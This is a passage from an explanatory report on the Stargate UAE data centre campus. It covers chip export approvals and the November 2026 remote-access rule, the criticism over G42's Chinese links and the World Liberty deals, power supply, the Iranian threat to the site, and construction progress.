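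On either reading, the approval covers too few processors to fill the first stage. The shortfall is about 60 per cent on one and just under 20 per cent on the other. The assumed overhead has little effect on the estimate. If the 200 megawatts covered only the racks, the site would hold about 107,000 processors and the shortfall would be larger. To fill the first stage, the partners would need other approvals, such as licences for the American operators or the exemption of July 2026.

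The reported annual quota, by contrast, would fill the whole 1-gigawatt cluster in less than a year and the 5-gigawatt campus in a little over four years. G42's annual share, a fifth of the quota, would more than fill the first stage. If the reported quota is accurate, G42's published approval of November 2025 covered about a third of one year's share, or 70 per cent if the department was counting modules.

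The UAE Embassy says the first 500 megawatts of the campus will come online in 2026, whereas The Straits Times and Hancock give 200 megawatts for Stargate UAE. The embassy may be including data centres for other tenants. At the same number of processors per megawatt, 500 megawatts would take about 213,000 processors, six times the number approved for G42 if the department counted each processor separately.

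### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent remote access to one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence to supply the chips themselves to a Chinese-owned company, even outside China, as the Bureau reminded them in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

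The new rule closes much of that gap by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot take delivery of chips for an American tenant and then freely transfer them to a Chinese one.

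"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. A GB300 processor is rated at roughly 60,000 at its fastest setting, so the threshold is about 200 processors, or three racks. The first stage of Stargate UAE would have more than a thousand racks. The operators could not avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several connected sites, because the Bureau adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a single unit.

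Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. These include Malaysia and Singapore but not the UAE.

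The rule should make little difference to Stargate UAE's business plan. The governments had already reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and for approved cloud providers, and OpenAI needs the computing power for its own products. Oracle is more exposed, because it rents computers to other companies and would have to know who ultimately owns each large customer.

The partners are building the cluster in stages, so a mistake in the first stage could delay later ones. If a Chinese customer had more than three racks in the first 200 megawatts, suppliers would need a licence for later chip deliveries to the same data centre. The Emirati government also has reason to be careful, because the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

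The rule took effect at once, but its details may still change because the Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration stopped enforcing it.

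## Criticism of the project and the threat from Iran

American officials were worried about G42's links to China well before anyone proposed Stargate UAE. The plan for the campus revived that worry and raised new ones, about the location of so much computing power, the Trump family's business dealings with Abu Dhabi and the demand for electricity. In 2026 the Iran war also put the site at physical risk.

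### G42's Chinese links

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American officials were concerned about G42's use of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and its dealings with other Chinese firms. These included BGI, a genetics company that had worked with G42 on Covid-19 testing and on a genetic database of the Emirati population. A fund associated with G42 also held a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024, the House of Representatives' select committee on China asked for export controls on G42.

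The committee feared that G42 would pass American technology to its Chinese partners. G42 could ship them chips, rent them computing time, or share what its engineers had learned. The campus would put more American technology at risk because it would need far more chips than G42 had ever owned. On 15 May 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the Gulf deals potentially dangerous because nobody had explained how the Emiratis and Saudis would keep the chips from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the select committee, also warned that China could exploit the deals.

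G42 had already responded to such criticism by promising to phase out Huawei equipment, and in February 2024 it said that it had sold its investments in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that smuggling would be easy to detect. A rack of AI servers is about eight feet tall and weighs around two tons, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count the racks.

Sacks is right that counting racks would reveal large-scale smuggling, but it would not reveal a Chinese customer using the machines over the internet. The licence conditions and the November 2026 rule on remote access deal with that risk more directly.

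The objection nearly kept G42 out of the deal. In July 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, the Commerce Department did not plan to approve Nvidia chips for G42, though it might later. The delay divided the administration, and some officials feared that Huawei, which was trying to sell its own chips in the Middle East, would take advantage of it. Jensen Huang told Trump in person that the agreement was important.

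The department approved G42's first chip purchases that November. In July 2026 it made G42 an approved entity under the new licence exemption. The US government now relies more on G42's continued good behaviour and less on checking each purchase in advance.

G42 gave up a minor shareholding in ByteDance for access to chips worth billions of dollars. It has a strong reason not to help Chinese companies, because it could lose that access if American officials caught it, but the incentive is weaker if they are unlikely to find out.

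### Computing power in an authoritarian state

According to The New York Times, some Trump administration officials feared in May 2025 that, even if no chips reached China, the United States was sending abroad an industry it wanted to build at home.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a related danger, that undemocratic countries with large data centres could in principle seize them and use the AI systems inside for their own purposes. He thought this less worrying than China, which develops advanced AI itself. Although Anthropic competes with OpenAI, his argument applies whoever operates the site, because the Emirati authorities could take control of the buildings, the power supply and the staff.

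The UAE's record on surveillance gives the concern some weight. In 2019 The New York Times reported allegations that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. G42 was reportedly the app's only registered shareholder. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, and its founders denied the allegations.

The administration replied that Americans would stay in charge. Gulf News' *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of phase 1* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, "American companies will operate the data centers." Sacks pointed to the UAE's promise of matching investment in the United States. If a site were seized, an American operator could cut it off from new models and software updates, though the models already stored there might remain usable.

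Matching investment would not prevent competition for equipment in the short run. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for all its customers, sending racks to Abu Dhabi makes American data centres wait longer for theirs.

Sacks and OpenAI also argued that the Gulf states would build AI data centres anyway, and would buy Chinese technology if they could not buy American. OpenAI presented its programme for foreign governments as an alternative to AI from authoritarian countries. The argument that the Gulf states would turn to China was weak for a project of this size in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. The UAE was in talks with Washington over 500,000 better chips a year.

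The argument is stronger over the long term, because Huawei can expand production and customers rarely like to change suppliers once they have written software for one company's chips. It is a good reason to sell American chips to the UAE, but a less convincing reason to build a 5-gigawatt campus there.

### The World Liberty affair

The conflict-of-interest objection concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's special envoy. World Liberty issues USD1, a stablecoin that it promises to exchange for one dollar. On 1 May 2025, Witkoff's son Zach, a co-founder of World Liberty, announced that MGX would use USD1 for its $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two weeks later, Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi.

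The choice of token was valuable to World Liberty. A stablecoin issuer invests the dollars it receives, usually in safe assets such as short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation. MGX could have paid with ordinary dollars or a better-established stablecoin.

On 31 January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a second deal, in which an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. Sheikh Tahnoon's G42 was seeking American chips at the time.

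Democrats in Congress objected to both deals. In May 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley asked the Office of Government Ethics to look into the Binance payment. Senator Chris Murphy tried to block an arms sale to the UAE, partly because of its investment in the president's family business, but the Senate voted him down in June. After the report about the 49 per cent stake, Warren called the deal corruption and said the administration should reverse its decision on the chips. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, opened an inquiry and asked World Liberty for documents, but he could not compel the company to provide them because his party was in the minority.

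World Liberty denied any connection between the investment and the chips, and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had taken part in the investment. Trump told reporters that he did not know about it and that his sons handled such matters. The White House said that his children managed his assets and that he had no conflict of interest.

Nobody has published evidence that the administration approved the chips in return for either deal. The New York Times investigated the stablecoin payment and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no proof that anyone had explicitly offered one for the other. The timing is also inconclusive. The Commerce Department was still holding back G42's chips in July 2025, six months after Sheikh Tahnoon's reported purchase, which is hard to explain if he had simply bought an approval. When G42's approval came, Saudi Arabia's Humain was approved for the same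 number of chips on the same day.

But the Saudi comparison is limited, because the Trump family's company also has property deals involving Saudi partners. A conflict of interest also does not require a bargain. If the reports are right, the president's family was receiving money from a foreign official whose company needed a decision from the president's administration, and the public learned of it only after the decision. That would be a serious conflict even if the officials who approved the chips knew nothing about the money.

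### Electricity

Zanon raised the question of power in October 2026, giving an estimate that the full campus would need a quarter as much electricity as the country currently uses. AI data centres run day and night, so a 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. The country's only nuclear plant, at Barakah in the west of Abu Dhabi, produces about 40 terawatt-hours a year, which Emirati homes and businesses already use.

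Neither the US Department of Commerce (2025) nor G42 specified how much of the campus's power would come from nuclear, solar and gas plants. The mix matters for emissions because the UAE can expand gas generation faster than it can build another nuclear plant.

Abu Dhabi has a plausible way to supply the first gigawatt. Masdar, its state renewable energy company, is building a 5.2-gigawatt solar farm with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, designed to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. It is expected to cost about $6 billion. Five such projects would power the whole campus for roughly $30 billion, or a fifth of what the campus itself might cost. They would need a great deal of land and equipment, but electricity looks more like an added expense than something that would stop the project.

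The early stages would add little to national demand, so the objection applies mainly to the part of the campus with no firm schedule.

### Criticism of SoftBank

No published criticism appears to target SoftBank for its part in Stargate UAE. The objections about China and the World Liberty deals concern G42, MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump administration. The objection about location mainly criticizes the American government and OpenAI. The doubts about SoftBank's finances concern its debts and its commitments elsewhere.

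SoftBank's obscure role probably explains this. A critic who wants to stop the chips, move the data centre or change its power supply has little reason to press a partner with no known control over any of them. SoftBank's association with the project could still do some damage to its reputation, since Son appeared at the launch alongside Sheikh Tahnoon.

### The war and the revised plan

The Iran war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

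In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war. Being close to the base may bring better air defences, but also puts the data centre next to one of Iran's most likely targets.

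Emirati state-backed companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting and kept building the campus, according to the Bloomberg story in الاقتصادية.

The war had a larger effect on the plans for later stages. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would stay where it was, with some protection against air attack. For the rest, officials were considering building underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east.

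The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their electronics. Blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems are likely additions. The spare systems may matter as much as strong walls, because an attacker can shut down a data centre by disabling only its transformers or cooling plant.

Putting the computers underground protects them, but they still produce just as much heat, and the equipment that releases it has to stay at the surface. Splitting up the campus limits how much one strike can destroy, but it leaves more power connections to build and more sites to defend. Separate sites can easily handle ChatGPT queries, but training a large model is harder across long distances because the chips constantly exchange data. A dispersed campus would therefore suit cloud services better than the largest training runs.

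Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Stan had no independent confirmation of the new design. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under "continuous review" for security and resilience. G42's statement is compatible with the sources' account, since the first phase could be on schedule while officials redesigned everything after it.

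Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official now at the Middle East Institute think tank in Washington, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had presented themselves as safe havens. The UAE had offered AI companies cheap energy, plenty of capital and a stable location. It can still offer the energy and capital, but has to spend more to make up for its reduced stability.

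### Finished buildings or running chips?

Khazna began work in June 2025 on the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. G42 paid for their construction, according to IEEE ComSoc. In December 2025 more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and builders had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, as Khaldoon Al Mubarak said in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

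The partners and outside observers have used different tests of progress:

| Date | Source | First 200 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Launch statement | Expected to "go live" in 2026 |
| December 2025 | Al Mubarak | "In place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | Under construction, projected to operate from 1 December |
| December 2026 | Nagraj | Two buildings completed |

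The December 2026 report came more than two months after the end of Al Mubarak's target quarter. That is a short delay for a project of this size, particularly during a war. Khazna's similar 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was running more than a year late.

Officials cited in GDN Online's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* also used the UAE Embassy's larger figure of 500 megawatts for the first phase. They may have added up several projects. Stargate UAE's 200 megawatts, the Ajman building's 100 and a 200-megawatt expansion that Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025 total 500. But Ajman is not part of the Abu Dhabi site, and the officials did not provide a breakdown.

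The later stages have no firm dates. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, an earlier construction update, reported that G42 had no confirmed completion time for the other 800 megawatts of the cluster or for the rest of the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, gives a median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt and a total capital cost of $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first stage. The cost estimate supports reading the widely quoted $30 billion as the price of the cluster alone. Epoch AI also thinks that G42 probably owns the chips, which would leave SoftBank even less to pay.

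On 8 December 2026, Nagraj reported the completion of buildings. A finished building still needs its power and cooling tested under load. Technicians then have to install the racks, connect them and run them for days or weeks to find faulty parts before OpenAI can use them. Some of this can happen while construction continues, and the first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May, so part of the cluster may already be running.

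Epoch AI's directory does not establish whether the cluster is in service. Its 18 November update listed the site's current power as zero, but its latest detailed satellite image was a year old, and its entry for 1 December was a forecast. Neither G42 nor OpenAI is known to have announced that the cluster is in service. The promise at launch was a live cluster in 2026, which the completed buildings do not yet fulfil.
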